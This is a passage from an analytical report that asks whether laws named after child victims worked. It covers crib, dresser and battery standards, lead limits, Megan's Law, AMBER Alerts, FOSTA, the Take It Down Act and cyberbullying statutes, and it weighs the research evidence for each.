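The provisions named after Danny Keysar in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 deal with both safety standards and recalls. Trade and consumer groups had already written voluntary standards for many infant products. Congress ordered the CPSC to turn these into binding rules, two kinds of product every six months, and to make them stricter wherever that would further reduce the risk. An outside laboratory must test each product, and the manufacturer must supply a registration card so that it can contact owners about a recall.

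The crib rule, which took effect in June 2011, required manufacturers to strengthen slats, mattress supports and hardware, and barred them from selling the traditional drop-side crib, which has a side that slides down. The CPSC had linked drop sides to at least 32 infant deaths since 2000. A later rule for folding play yards, the kind of product that killed Danny, requires side rails that do not form a sharp V when they fold.

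The law closely addresses the cause of death, although a registration card works only if the buyer sends it in, and it helps little once the product changes hands. The law also covers old products unusually well. Most safety standards leave them in use, as the refrigerator law did, but Congress barred childcare centres and hotels from using cribs that did not meet the new rule and gave them until the end of 2012 to replace them. Thrift shops could no longer sell the old cribs, but private households could keep theirs.

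The outcome data don't show whether the law reduced crib deaths, or by how much. Crib deaths fell by 80 percent between 1973 and 2018, according to the National Consumers League (2026), an advocacy group citing the CPSC. That period begins 35 years before the law passed and includes the first federal crib standard, several voluntary ones and many recalls. Most deaths in cribs now involve pillows, blankets and other soft bedding, which a rule about rails and slats does not cover. Nobody seems to have published a study that separates the effect of the 2011 standard from these other influences.

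### Dressers

The STURDY Act of December 2022 is short for Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth and does not carry a victim's name. Its main campaigners were Parents Against Tip-Overs, a group of families whose children had died. In a typical death, a small child pulls out several drawers and climbs them. The open drawers and the child's weight move the centre of gravity forward, and the dresser falls and pins the child.

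In the industry's earlier voluntary test, a technician hung 50 pounds on one open drawer of an empty dresser. Congress required tests that account for carpet, full drawers, several drawers open at once, and the force of a climbing child of up to 60 pounds, most of which the earlier test left out. The CPSC had finished its own strict rule a few weeks before the act passed. The industry then revised its standard to meet the new requirements, and in 2023 the Commission adopted that version, ASTM F2057-23, in place of its own rule. The standard applies to dressers and similar units at least 27 inches tall made since 1 September 2023.

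Tip-over injuries to children were already falling when the dresser standard took effect. CPSC's *TVs and Furniture on the Holiday Shopping List* gives an average of 11,100 children a year treated in emergency rooms after tip-overs from 2017 to 2019. CPSC (2024) reported 17,800 people injured a year, 44 percent of them children, or about 7,800 children. The agency published that figure five months after the standard took effect, too early for new dressers to have changed it.

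CPSC (2025) says that its campaign urging parents to fix furniture to the wall, which began in 2015, contributed to a fall of nearly 50 percent in tip-over injuries and deaths. The agency had no comparison group, so this is weak evidence that protection works when it depends on parents to act. Over the same years, thin televisions replaced heavy ones that people had often stood on dressers, and Ikea recalled 29 million chests and dressers in 2016 after several toddlers died. Families also avoided emergency rooms during the pandemic.

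The act does not cover some tip-overs, such as televisions falling on their own, which account for 16 percent of injuries according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC report says nearly 20,000 tipover injuries required emergency*. Dressers also last for decades, so any effect will take years to appear in the figures.

### Button batteries

Reese Hamsmith was 18 months old when she died in December 2020. Two months earlier she had swallowed a button battery from a remote control, and it burned through her oesophagus, according to CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died*. When a battery lodges in the throat, moist tissue completes the circuit, and the current produces a caustic fluid that can cause severe chemical burns within two hours.

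Under Reese's Law, passed in August 2022, a battery compartment must require either a tool or two separate, simultaneous hand movements to open. It must also stay shut when a laboratory drops, crushes and twists the product. Products must carry warnings, and loose batteries must come in child-resistant packs. For the technical details, the CPSC adopted UL 4200A, a standard from the testing company UL that dates back to 2015 in earlier versions.

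In 2010, Toby Litovitz and colleagues, who run a national battery-ingestion hotline, published figures on where children under six got the batteries they swallowed. About 62 percent of the children had taken the battery out of a product, 8 percent had taken it from packaging, and 30 percent had found it loose. The law addresses the sources of roughly 70 percent of cases, though only as households replace their old remotes, scales and candles. It does little about spent batteries left on a table.

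No one has published ingestion figures that would show whether the law has worked. Injuries were rising before it passed. Mark Chandler and colleagues estimated in *Pediatrics* in 2022 that battery injuries sent about 7,000 American children a year to emergency rooms between 2010 and 2019, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. Because of that rise, a later fall would be easier to credit to legislation than the fall in tip-over injuries.

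Toys for children under 14 are exempt because a separate toy standard covers them. Reese's mother, Trista Hamsmith, asked the CPSC to apply the stricter rule to toys, but by mid-2025 the proposal had stalled. Richard Trumka, a former commissioner, told CBS News that the agency's leadership had given in to industry. The Toy Association replied that the science had not shown that the current toy standard was flawed or that the new proposals would make toys safer. The exemption did not affect Reese's case, since a remote control is not a toy.

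### Dialling 911

In December 2013 Kari Hunt's estranged husband attacked and killed her in a motel room in Marshall, Texas. Her nine-year-old daughter tried four times to call 911 from the room's telephone. The calls failed because the motel's system required callers to dial 9 first for an outside line, which the child did not know.

Kari's Law, signed in February 2018, covers the multi-line telephone systems that offices, hotels and campuses use. Anyone must be able to reach 911 by dialling only those three digits, and the system must alert a front desk or security office that someone has called 911. The Federal Communications Commission's detailed rules apply to systems manufactured, sold or installed after 16 February 2020, so a hotel does not have to change an older one.

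The requirement can be met with a software setting that costs little, and compliance can be checked with one test call. Whether the law saves lives is unknown, because nobody counted failed 911 calls from such telephones before it passed, and nobody seems to have counted them since. Several hotel chains had already changed their systems voluntarily after the publicity, and guests increasingly carry mobile phones. Help might not have arrived in time for Kari Hunt even if her daughter's call had gone through, but the law addresses a fault that her death exposed and that also matters in a fire or a heart attack.

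### What the better laws have in common

The evidence is strongest for the laws on drain covers, cameras and 1950s refrigerator doors. In each case the harm had one physical cause, manufacturers could build the remedy into the product, and a laboratory could test whether they had. The regulator also had a draft standard or could write one from its own tests.

| Law | What the test measures | Standard when Congress acted | Evidence on injuries |
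|---|---|---|---|
| Pool drains | Hair tangling and suction at a given flow | Existed | Deaths fell faster than the earlier trend |
| Rear visibility | Whether the driver can see a marked zone | None; NHTSA developed one | Fewer crashes in cars with cameras |
| Cribs | Strength, gaps and folding | Voluntary versions existed | Deaths already falling; effect not isolated |
| Dressers | Stability under a climbing child's weight | Commission rule just finished | Injuries already falling; too early to tell |
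| Button batteries | Whether the compartment stays shut | Voluntary version existed | None published |
| Dialling 911 | Whether the call connects | None needed | None published |

The pool law allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the same act and agency addressed both drain entrapments and ordinary drownings in the same pools. Entrapment deaths nearly stopped, while the number of young children drowning hardly changed. Entrapment has one mechanism, but a child can drown because a gate was open, an adult looked away or a ladder was left down, and the law's measures against those causes depended on parents and state legislatures.

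Three successes are not many to generalise from. Having a draft standard seems to matter less than the other features, since NHTSA had none when Congress acted and took years to write one, but its rule still appears to work. Kari's Law addresses a single technical cause and has a built-in remedy and an easy test, but there is no evidence about its results. These features help explain why a law acts on the cause of a harm, but whether anyone can show that it saved lives depends on how common the harm was and whether anyone recorded it.

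### The lead rules

The lead limits in the same 2008 act are the hardest case for this explanation because they had nearly all of the features and still went badly. In 2006, four-year-old Jarnell Brown, of Minneapolis, died after swallowing a bracelet charm made almost entirely of lead. The following year, Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Lead is a single physical cause that manufacturers can leave out and laboratories can measure to a few parts per million.

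Congress limited lead in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 or under, first to 600 parts per million and then to 100 by 2011. An outside laboratory had to test each product. The limits applied to goods already in shops, and a company could get an exemption only by showing that a child would not absorb any lead.

Almost nothing made of metal could qualify for an exemption from the lead limit. Dealers stopped selling children's motorbikes and all-terrain vehicles because parts such as valves and battery terminals contained lead. CPSC staff worried that children would instead ride adult machines, which are far more dangerous to them. Thrift shops threw out children's clothes, and libraries were unsure whether they could lend older picture books.

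The cost of testing fell hardest on small makers. A laboratory might charge several hundred dollars or more to test one design, with a separate test for each material and colour. A large company could spread that cost over a hundred thousand toys, but a workshop might make only 50 wooden trains. The CPSC repeatedly postponed enforcing the testing rules while it looked for a way round the statute.

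Congress corrected much of this in August 2011, with almost no opposition. The amending law applied the 100-part limit only to products made after it took effect. It exempted off-road vehicles, ordinary books and most second-hand goods. Manufacturers with annual sales of $1 million or less could skip outside testing for many requirements on products they made in small batches, but not for lead paint or cribs.

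The limit failed because it measured an object's total lead content instead of how much lead could get out of it and into a child's body. A swallowed charm releases a great deal of lead in stomach acid, while a tyre valve releases almost none. The CPSC had already made this distinction in its 2005 policy on children's metal jewellery, which used total lead content only as a first screen and then tested how much lead came out in acid. A crib test measures the gap that could trap a neck, so its result tracks the danger, whereas total lead content often did not.

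The rules probably kept some dangerous charms and paint off the market. Their effect on children's health is very hard to detect, because blood lead levels had already been falling for three decades as the country stopped using leaded petrol and paint, and old house paint remained the main source of exposure.

### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

Four of the six laws, and the lead rules, depend on the CPSC. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic commissioners. A federal judge briefly reinstated them, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. An appeals court ruled for the president in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). The judge closed the case on 30 November (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

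The dismissals left two commissioners, who voted to hand almost all of the Commission's powers to the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, before one of them resigned in August 2025. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether that was lawful, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. The agency had a single commissioner for about a year. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced on 8 September that two new members had restored its quorum.

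The agency's staff also fell from 525 to 445 during the 2025 fiscal year, according to the inspector general's count in *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (Dentel, 2025). Support offices lost more than a fifth of their people, while field and laboratory staff fell by about 8 percent, so the cuts spared inspection to some extent. The administration has requested $135 million for 2027, which the National Consumers League puts at 10 percent below 2025, and has proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

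The agency's leaders say enforcement has improved. Consumer Federation of America's *Online Marketplaces Are Fueling an American Product Safety Crisis* (2025) acknowledges that the CPSC had issued 376 recalls and warnings by 18 September 2025, more than in all of 2024, but the group also took the number as a sign of how many dangerous goods were arriving through online sellers. Dentel praised the new leadership for dealing with old management failures and, according to CPSC, did so again in October 2026, while still listing resources as a challenge. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. Recall totals cannot settle the disagreement, because they rise both when inspectors work harder and when more products are dangerous.

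Rule-making has slowed. In August 2025 the agency withdrew four proposed rules, including one for table saws that its own analysts had expected to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year. In *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, Feldman argues for concentrating on hazards where federal action can save lives, and for White House review of major rules.

The table-saw rule had most of the features of a good product law. The hazard was a hand touching a blade, the remedy was a saw that reacts on contact, and a laboratory could test that reaction. But no statute ordered the Commission to adopt the rule. Congress had ordered standards for drain covers, cribs, dressers and batteries, so those stayed in force when the agency's priorities changed. The proposal to extend the battery rule to toys had no such protection. Congress's orders may be the most lasting thing that the families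 behind these laws obtained.

A safety standard still needs people to enforce it. An outside laboratory must test cribs before sale, but dresser makers certify their own products. Even outside testing went wrong with drain covers until CPSC investigators looked into it. Recalls also take staff time. In November 2026, Parents Against Tip-Overs was pressing the agency about a September dresser recall in which, according to Product Safety Letter (2026), owners might wait four months for a remedy.

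## Have child protection laws named after victims reduced the crimes behind them?

Laws against crime have to change what people do, which is harder than strengthening a crib. Megan's Law, the most thoroughly studied, seems to have had little effect on how often convicted sex offenders commit new crimes. AMBER Alerts help police recover some abducted children, though probably few of those in the greatest danger. Researchers have studied the laws on online pharmacies, sex advertising and intimate images less, and most of the evidence is about how officials have used them.

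### Megan's Law and the Adam Walsh Act

Registration requires a convicted sex offender to give the police an address after release, and notification passes that address to the public. In 1994 Congress required every state to set up a register, in an act named after Jacob Wetterling, an 11-year-old abducted in Minnesota five years earlier. Megan Kanka's murder in the summer of 1994 led New Jersey to add notification, and Congress required it nationally in 1996.

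The presumed cause of these crimes is a dangerous man whose neighbours do not know he has a record. That was true of Megan's murder, and a warning might well have kept her out of her killer's house. But the man who confessed in 2016 to killing Jacob had no conviction for a sex offence at the time of the murder, so a register would not have listed him.

Most sexual offences look more like the second case than the first. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, cite a New York study in which first-time offenders made up over 95 percent of arrests for sexual offences. They also report that more than 90 percent of offenders know their victims. Even among 136 serious offenders in Massachusetts, only 27 percent had an earlier conviction that would have put them on the state's register.

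A law could still reduce reoffending among the people it does list. *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) compares more than 300,000 reported sex offences in 15 states before and after each state introduced registration and notification, which happened at different times. Registration appeared to reduce offences by about 13 percent for a register of average size. The fall was concentrated in offences against people the offender knew, such as friends and neighbours, with little sign of a fall in offences against strangers. Police who know which offenders live nearby can find a suspect faster, and this probably deters people whom a victim could identify anyway.

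Public notification seemed to deter people who were not on a register, presumably because they did not want to be listed, but Prescott and Rockoff also found signs that it increased offending among those already listed. People can lose a job or a home when they are publicly listed, which leaves them with less reason to fear prison.

Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, found no benefit in three tests. Rates of rape and sexual abuse did not fall after states created registries or opened them to the public. Among sex offenders released from prison in 15 states in 1994, those who had to register were rearrested about as often as those who did not. And in Washington, D.C., knowing where registered offenders lived did not help predict where sexual crimes took place, though a worried parent might use the list for that purpose.

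In New Jersey, where Megan lived, the criminologist Kristen Zgoba and colleagues have run several studies comparing men released before and after the law. The longest, *Megan's Law 20 Years Later*, which Zgoba published with Wesley Jennings and Laura Salerno in 2018, followed 547 people for an average of 15 years. The two groups reoffended at the same rate.

Zgoba and Mitchell then pooled 18 studies from across the country. The combined odds ratio was 0.96, where 1 means no difference and a lower figure means less reoffending. The uncertainty range was 0.69 to 1.35, so the result is compatible with either a substantial decrease or a substantial increase in reoffending. Six studies found significantly less reoffending under the laws and five found significantly more.

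The pooled figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. One of the 18 studies, a doctoral dissertation on Maryland, put the odds of reoffending an implausible 25 times higher under registration. A simple average of the other 17 gives an odds ratio of about 0.79, and dropping the most favourable study as well gives about 0.87. Neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect, but both lean towards a modest benefit. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because 328,260 of its 474,640 "individuals" are reported offences counted by Prescott and Rockoff.

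A small benefit from registration therefore remains plausible. The case for notification, which lawmakers added after Megan's death, is weaker. The most favourable result for notification comes from Minnesota, which actively warns neighbourhoods only about the offenders it considers most dangerous. Grant Duwe and William Donnay reported in 2008 that the odds of a new sexual offence were about 70 percent lower among those offenders than in a comparison group, though the sample was only 310.

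President Bush signed the Adam Walsh Act in July 2006, 25 years to the day after someone abducted six-year-old Adam from a Florida department store. That delay was far longer than those Fanarraga usually found. The Act sorts sex offenders into three tiers by the crime they were convicted of, and those in the top tier must register for life. Police eventually blamed a drifter for Adam's abduction, and a list of home addresses would have been little use against him.

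The Adam Walsh Act sorts offenders into tiers by conviction, which is easy to check but a poor guide to risk. In a 2016 comparison of four states by Zgoba and colleagues, the tiers predicted new sexual offences badly, and standard risk scores did better. Risk also falls by about half for every five years a person spends in the community without offending, according to research that Zgoba and Mitchell cite. By 2021 American registers held more than 935,000 people, many of whom posed little danger, and parents could not easily tell from the list who was dangerous. Only 17 states had fully implemented the Act by then, although the others lose some federal money.

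### AMBER Alerts and crime control theatre

In January 1996 a man seized nine-year-old Amber Hagerman as she rode her bicycle in Arlington, Texas. A witness described his truck, but police had no quick way to tell the public what to look for. They found her body four days later and have never identified the killer. A local woman, Diana Simone, suggested that broadcasters interrupt programmes for an abducted child as they did for dangerous weather, according to the IAED Journal, a magazine for emergency dispatchers. Local stations started such a system that October, and Congress gave it national support in 2003.

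The alert addresses a real gap in Amber's case, but it has to work very fast. About three-quarters of children murdered by kidnappers die within three hours. In The Baylor Lariat's *Amber Alerts, are they as effective as portrayed?* (2020), the criminologist Timothy Griffin says he found that police issued the alert within that time in fewer than 37 percent of cases. The delay is partly because police are supposed to confirm that a case meets strict criteria before they send an alert, so that the public does not start to ignore them.

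In 2008, Griffin and the psychologist Monica Miller used AMBER Alerts to introduce the idea of crime control theatre, meaning measures that only appear to control crime. They argued, without accusing anyone of bad faith, that the kidnappings people have in mind are too rare and too quick for a public appeal to stop, and that the recoveries officials celebrate mostly involve children who were in less danger.

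Two later studies support the second half of that argument. *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes* (Griffin, 2010) reviewed 333 publicised successes and found that few involved a clear threat to the child's life. *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined* (Griffin, Williams and Kadleck, 2022) used news reports to trace the outcomes of 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015. The best predictor of the outcome was the abductor's relationship to the child. Cases in which the alert led to a recovery looked much like those in which the child came home safely without its help, so Griffin and colleagues suggest that many of the "saved" children would have survived anyway. Even on the critics' own figures, though, an alert helps to recover the child in about a quarter of cases.

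The people who run the system give those recoveries more weight. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children credits the alerts with bringing back more than 1,200 children. Steve Benefield, whose non-profit issues regional alerts for 14 counties around Houston, calls them "absolutely a crucial resource" in *Texas Amber Alert effectiveness questioned amid surge in issuance* (Jones, 2024). Supporters add that alerts may deter kidnappers or persuade them to release a child. News reports could easily miss these effects.

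Both sides may be right about what they are counting. Recovering a child from a parent without custody rights is worthwhile, and some of those parents are violent. But the Lariat reports that the Justice Department has said the programme has saved hundreds of lives, and the studies give little support for that claim. The most serious kidnappings by strangers or slight acquaintances number about a hundred a year in the United States, so even if the system saved several children annually, the effect would be hard to detect in national figures.

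It is easy to call a law theatre, so the label needs a test. In later work, Miller, Griffin and a colleague listed four marks of such laws: the law responds to a moral panic, people accept it without question, it appeals to a mythic story of rescue, and it fails in practice. Only the last mark bears on whether a law works. The refrigerator law also came out of public horror, yet it probably saved children. The label would be weaker if places with the law had fewer crimes or quicker arrests than similar places without it. Failing that, it would help to find cases in which the law interrupted a crime already heading towards serious harm.

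By that standard, registration does not clearly deserve the label, since Prescott and Rockoff found fewer offences against people the offender knew. Notification comes closer to deserving it, except perhaps in Minnesota's narrow form. AMBER Alerts deserve it if the claim is that they save lives, but not if the claim is that they help find missing children.

After a delivery driver abducted and killed seven-year-old Athena Strand in 2022, Texas tried to shorten the delay by creating the Athena Alert, which lets police warn people nearby before they have confirmed an abduction. This directly addresses the problem Griffin identified, but it also means more alerts for people to ignore. Nobody seems to have measured the result yet.

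### The Ryan Haight Act

Ryan Haight had never met the doctor who prescribed his painkiller, so the Act named after him requires doctors to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet, with some exceptions for telemedicine. A healthy 18-year-old would have found it much harder to get a strong painkiller face to face than through a web form.

No one seems to have carefully counted rogue internet pharmacies before and after the Act took effect in 2009. Officials at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) later told Congress that the American websites shipping painkillers in bulk had largely disappeared, but that some of the trade had moved to walk-in clinics in Florida. Doctors at these "pill mills" saw their customers in person, if only for a few minutes, and so complied with the examination rule that had closed the websites. The rule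 also could not do much about illegal sellers, who never asked for a prescription.

The rule affected legitimate doctors for longer. The Act required the DEA to create a special registration for doctors who wanted to prescribe by telemedicine. In 2018 Congress gave the agency a year to do it, but the DEA missed the deadline. When the pandemic began in 2020, the government used the Act's separate exception for public health emergencies to drop the in-person visit. It has kept extending that arrangement, and the fourth extension, which the DEA (2025) issued with the health department, runs to 31 December 2026.

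The agency proposed a special registration in January 2025 but had not finalized it when it issued that extension, according to the law firm McDermott. Permanent rules cover only narrower groups, including people in treatment for opioid addiction and veterans. Eighteen years after the Act passed, most remote prescribing of controlled drugs still depends on a temporary waiver of the Act's main requirement.

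The waiver has its own risks. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder of Done, a telehealth company, over a scheme to supply stimulants to people who did not need them. Some check on remote prescribing is clearly necessary. But physical presence, like a toy's total lead content, is a proxy for what matters, in this case whether a competent doctor has properly assessed the patient. Requiring it could allow a pill mill to prescribe while blocking a careful psychiatrist who sees patients by video.

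### FOSTA and Backpage

Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, in 2018. It targeted Backpage, a classified advertising site where traffickers sold women and children. In 2016, a man murdered 16-year-old Desiree Robinson after finding her through the site, and her mother testified in support of changing the law.

FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties for reckless disregard of trafficking. It also narrowed Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In 2016, a federal appeals court had relied on Section 230 to reject a suit against Backpage by three trafficked girls, so this change addressed an obstacle that victims had faced.

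Federal agents seized Backpage five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. Prosecutors used older laws to do it, and they mostly kept using those laws afterwards. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal charge once in three years. They told GAO that the law was new and that they had succeeded with other charges. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine that opposed the law, counted six prosecutions of similar sites since 2018, five of them without FOSTA charges. No victim had won damages under FOSTA's new provisions either.

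The audit also reported that many site owners moved their operations abroad and the trade scattered across smaller sites, which made it harder for American investigators to obtain evidence. Because the seizure and FOSTA came within a week of each other, nobody can say how much of this the law caused.

Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter that it would be premature to call the law useless after three years. There seems to have been no official evaluation since. Courts have shaped the law more than prosecutors have. In 2022 a federal appeals court limited victims' suits to cases where the website itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking. The next year another court upheld the criminal provision by reading it narrowly, as a ban on aiding and abetting prostitution.

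The law may also have harmed people it was not meant to affect, and Congress had no plan to measure such side effects. Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers, surveyed 98 people who worked online. About a third reported more violence from clients after 2018, which many linked to losing the sites where they had screened clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common this was.

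### The Take It Down Act

Living victims drove the Take It Down Act of 2025. In 2023 a classmate in Texas used AI to make fake nude images of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and shared them on Snapchat, where some stayed up for about nine months. She and her mother took the problem to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill in 2024. Survivors can tell legislators exactly where the system failed, and the bill directly addressed that failure.

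One part of the Act, like many cyberbullying laws, punishes the person responsible. Publishing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to, is now a federal crime, even if the images were made with AI. The other part has required platforms since 19 May 2026 to offer a way to request removal, and to take down an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). The FTC enforces this duty with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The duty covers most sites and apps that host users' posts (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

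The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came from Ohio. James Strahler harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated sexual images, sent some of the fakes to one victim's co-workers, and made abusive images of local boys, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, as Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars for 15 Years*. Most of that sentence must reflect his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, because the Act allows at most two years for publishing a fake image of an adult. The Act did add a charge specifically for what he had done to the women, in a state with no deepfake law of its own.

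Action against platforms has been slower. The FTC wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, and the day after it sent warning letters to 12 sites that offer "nudify" tools. In September it was telling victims how to report platforms that ignored them (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). By early December it did not appear to have sued a platform. Complaints to the agency could show how often platforms miss the 48-hour limit, if the agency publishes them.

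Free-speech groups object to the Take It Down Act's removal duty because it lacks two safeguards found in the similar system under American copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and penalises false requests. Platforms risk a large fine for leaving an image up but almost nothing for removing a lawful one, so people may use false requests to get rid of material they dislike. There is not yet much evidence of how often they do.

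The duty fits Elliston Berry's case closely, because the images were public and a company could have removed them. It fits sextortion less well, because the scammer persuades a teenager to send an intimate picture and then demands money to keep it private. Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder to stop* (2026) reports that such cases were still rising in November, six months after the duty began, and that some have ended in death. The Act makes the threat a crime, but many scammers are in countries such as Nigeria, where American prosecutors have trouble reaching them. The 48-hour deadline starts only once the picture is online and someone has asked for its removal, and by then the teenager may have been blackmailed in private messages for days.

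## What happened to the laws passed after suicides linked to online abuse?

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images. Broader laws against online abuse have to deal with insults and rumours, most of which look like ordinary speech when taken one at a time. Courts struck down South Korea's main rule, part of Missouri's law and all of Nova Scotia's. Japan's tougher penalties are still in force, although complaints there keep rising. The most encouraging evidence comes from American laws that require schools to deal with bullying.

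A suicide usually has several causes, so the causal chain in each of these cases is partly an assumption that lawmakers made.

### Megan Meier and the American laws

Megan Meier, a 13-year-old from O'Fallon, Missouri, died by suicide in October 2006. She had been talking on the social network MySpace to "Josh Evans", a fictional 16-year-old boy. According to the federal indictment, Lori Drew, the mother of a former classmate, had set up the profile with others, flirted with Megan for a few weeks and then made the boy hostile to her. The press began covering the story about a year later, according to the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, and local prosecutors decided that Drew had committed no crime.

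Federal prosecutors then charged Drew in Los Angeles, where MySpace kept its servers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. They argued that she had used MySpace's computers without authorisation because a fake profile broke the site's terms of service. The jury acquitted her of the felony charge, which required an intent to inflict emotional distress, and convicted her of the misdemeanour version.

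In *United States v. Drew* (2009), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California threw out those convictions. He reasoned that if every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime, anyone who lied about their height on a profile would be a criminal, and so would Megan, who was a year below MySpace's minimum age. Prosecutors did not appeal.

In April 2009 Representative Linda Sánchez introduced the *Megan Meier Cyberbullying Prevention Act* (2009) in the U.S. House. It proposed up to two years in prison for electronic messages meant to harass someone or cause substantial emotional distress, if they supported "severe, repeated, and hostile behavior". eSchool News' *Lawmakers seek ways to stop cyber bullying* (2009) reports that members of a House subcommittee could not see how to reconcile this with free speech. The bill never reached a vote. Drew might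 not have been convicted under it anyway, because her jury had already declined to find that she used MySpace in order to inflict distress, and the bill required a similar intent.

Missouri changed its harassment law in 2008. One provision came close to Megan's case. It covered anyone who recklessly frightened or distressed a person aged 17 or under without good cause, with a heavier penalty for offenders aged 21 or over. Another made it a crime to make "repeated unwanted communication to another person", whatever the sender's purpose. The state's Supreme Court struck down the second provision in 2012, in the case of a man accused of harassing his former wife. The judges thought it could apply to a teacher who kept calling on a pupil after the pupil had asked to be left alone, according to KBIA's *Mo. court strikes down part of 2008 harassment law* (2012).

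Megan's mother, Tina Meier, told the Southeast Missourian that the ruling weakened existing protections and that harassment was already hard to prosecute. But the court struck down the part of the law least relevant to Megan's case. It left in place a ban on acts meant to frighten or intimidate, and it did not rule on the provision about minors.

Two other American courts rejected cyberbullying laws in cases that did involve teenagers. New York's highest court struck down an Albany County law in 2014, after prosecutors charged a high school student with posting classmates' photographs alongside sexual comments. In 2016 North Carolina's Supreme Court struck down a state ban on posting personal or sexual information about a minor to torment them. Both courts accepted that protecting children from bullying was a legitimate aim, but found that the laws also covered much other speech.

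All these laws tried to punish the sender after the event. None dealt with the fake profile or with a girl having an account on a site she was too young to use. A MySpace executive testified that the company at one point received about 230,000 new accounts a day and generally did not check whether they followed its terms.

### Rehtaeh Parsons, Amanda Todd and Canada's two laws

Rehtaeh Parsons, a 17-year-old from the Halifax area of Nova Scotia, died by suicide in April 2013. Teenagers had passed around a photograph of what she said was her sexual assault, and some had tormented her over it for more than a year. Police had investigated but laid no charges.

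Nova Scotia's legislature passed the Cyber-safety Act about a month later, drawing partly on a 2012 task force report. A target of cyberbullying, or a parent or police officer acting for a child, could ask a justice of the peace for a protection order. The order could require the other person to stop all contact and delete posts, and anyone who disobeyed it risked a fine of C$5,000 or six months in jail. Victims could also sue, and parents shared liability for what their children did, according to Gowling WLG's *Constitutional challenges bring an end to Canada's only provincial cyberbullying-specific legislation* (2016).

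The Act defined cyberbullying as any electronic communication that the sender should expect to cause distress or to harm someone's self-esteem or reputation. The definition applied even if the message was true or did no harm.

The Act ended with *Crouch v. Snell* (2015), a Supreme Court of Nova Scotia case between two adults, Giles Crouch and Robert Snell, who had run a company together. Snell had written a series of barbed posts that mostly did not name Crouch. One compared Crouch's appearance on the television news to "asking a plumber for medical advice". Justice Glen McDougall confirmed the order against Snell because the posts plainly met the Act's definition, then struck down the whole Act.

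McDougall called the Act, and its definition of cyberbullying in particular, "a colossal failure". He also objected that applicants went to a justice of the peace without notifying the accused, even when the accused's identity was known. The province replied that online messages spread fast and that bullies are often anonymous, but the Act did not limit hearings without notice to those situations. The Act also required the justice of the peace to decide whether the bullying was likely to continue, but gave no guidance on how to do so.

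The province had offered no concrete evidence of the Act's effects. McDougall presumed that it had done some good, but not enough to outweigh the harm to free expression. He refused to give the legislature a year to fix it.

The Act addressed part of the presumed sequence of events, because an order could quickly stop a known harasser. It is harder to see how orders against individuals could have stopped a whole circle of teenagers from sharing a photograph. The photograph was already illegal as child pornography because Rehtaeh was under 18, but the authorities did not use that law in time. Police reopened the case after her death, and two young men pleaded guilty.

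The replacement, the Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act, came into force in 2018. A message now counts as cyberbullying only if it harms or is likely to harm someone's health or well-being, and the sender intended that harm or was reckless about it. The sender can raise defences, such as fair comment on a matter of public interest. Applicants go to the province's Supreme Court, where the other side can normally respond before a judge makes an order.

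These changes meet most of McDougall's objections, but a court application is slower and more expensive, and speed was the main attraction of the first Act. The first judgment under the new law, in 2019, again concerned adults. A woman's former husband and his partner had attacked her on Facebook.

Canada's federal law is more closely linked to Amanda Todd, a 15-year-old from British Columbia who died by suicide in October 2012. A man she had met online had blackmailed her for years with an intimate image and sent it to people she knew. Parliament passed Bill C-13, the Protecting Canadians from Online Crime Act, in December 2014. It made sharing someone's intimate image without consent a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

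Most of Bill C-13 dealt with police powers. It created orders to preserve data, let police obtain some records on a lower standard of suspicion, and protected companies that handed over data voluntarily. Much of this came from Bill C-30, which the government had abandoned in early 2013 after a public outcry over privacy. Amanda's mother, Carol Todd, told a parliamentary committee that she did not want other children to lose their privacy in her daughter's name, and asked it to separate the police powers from the rest of the bill.

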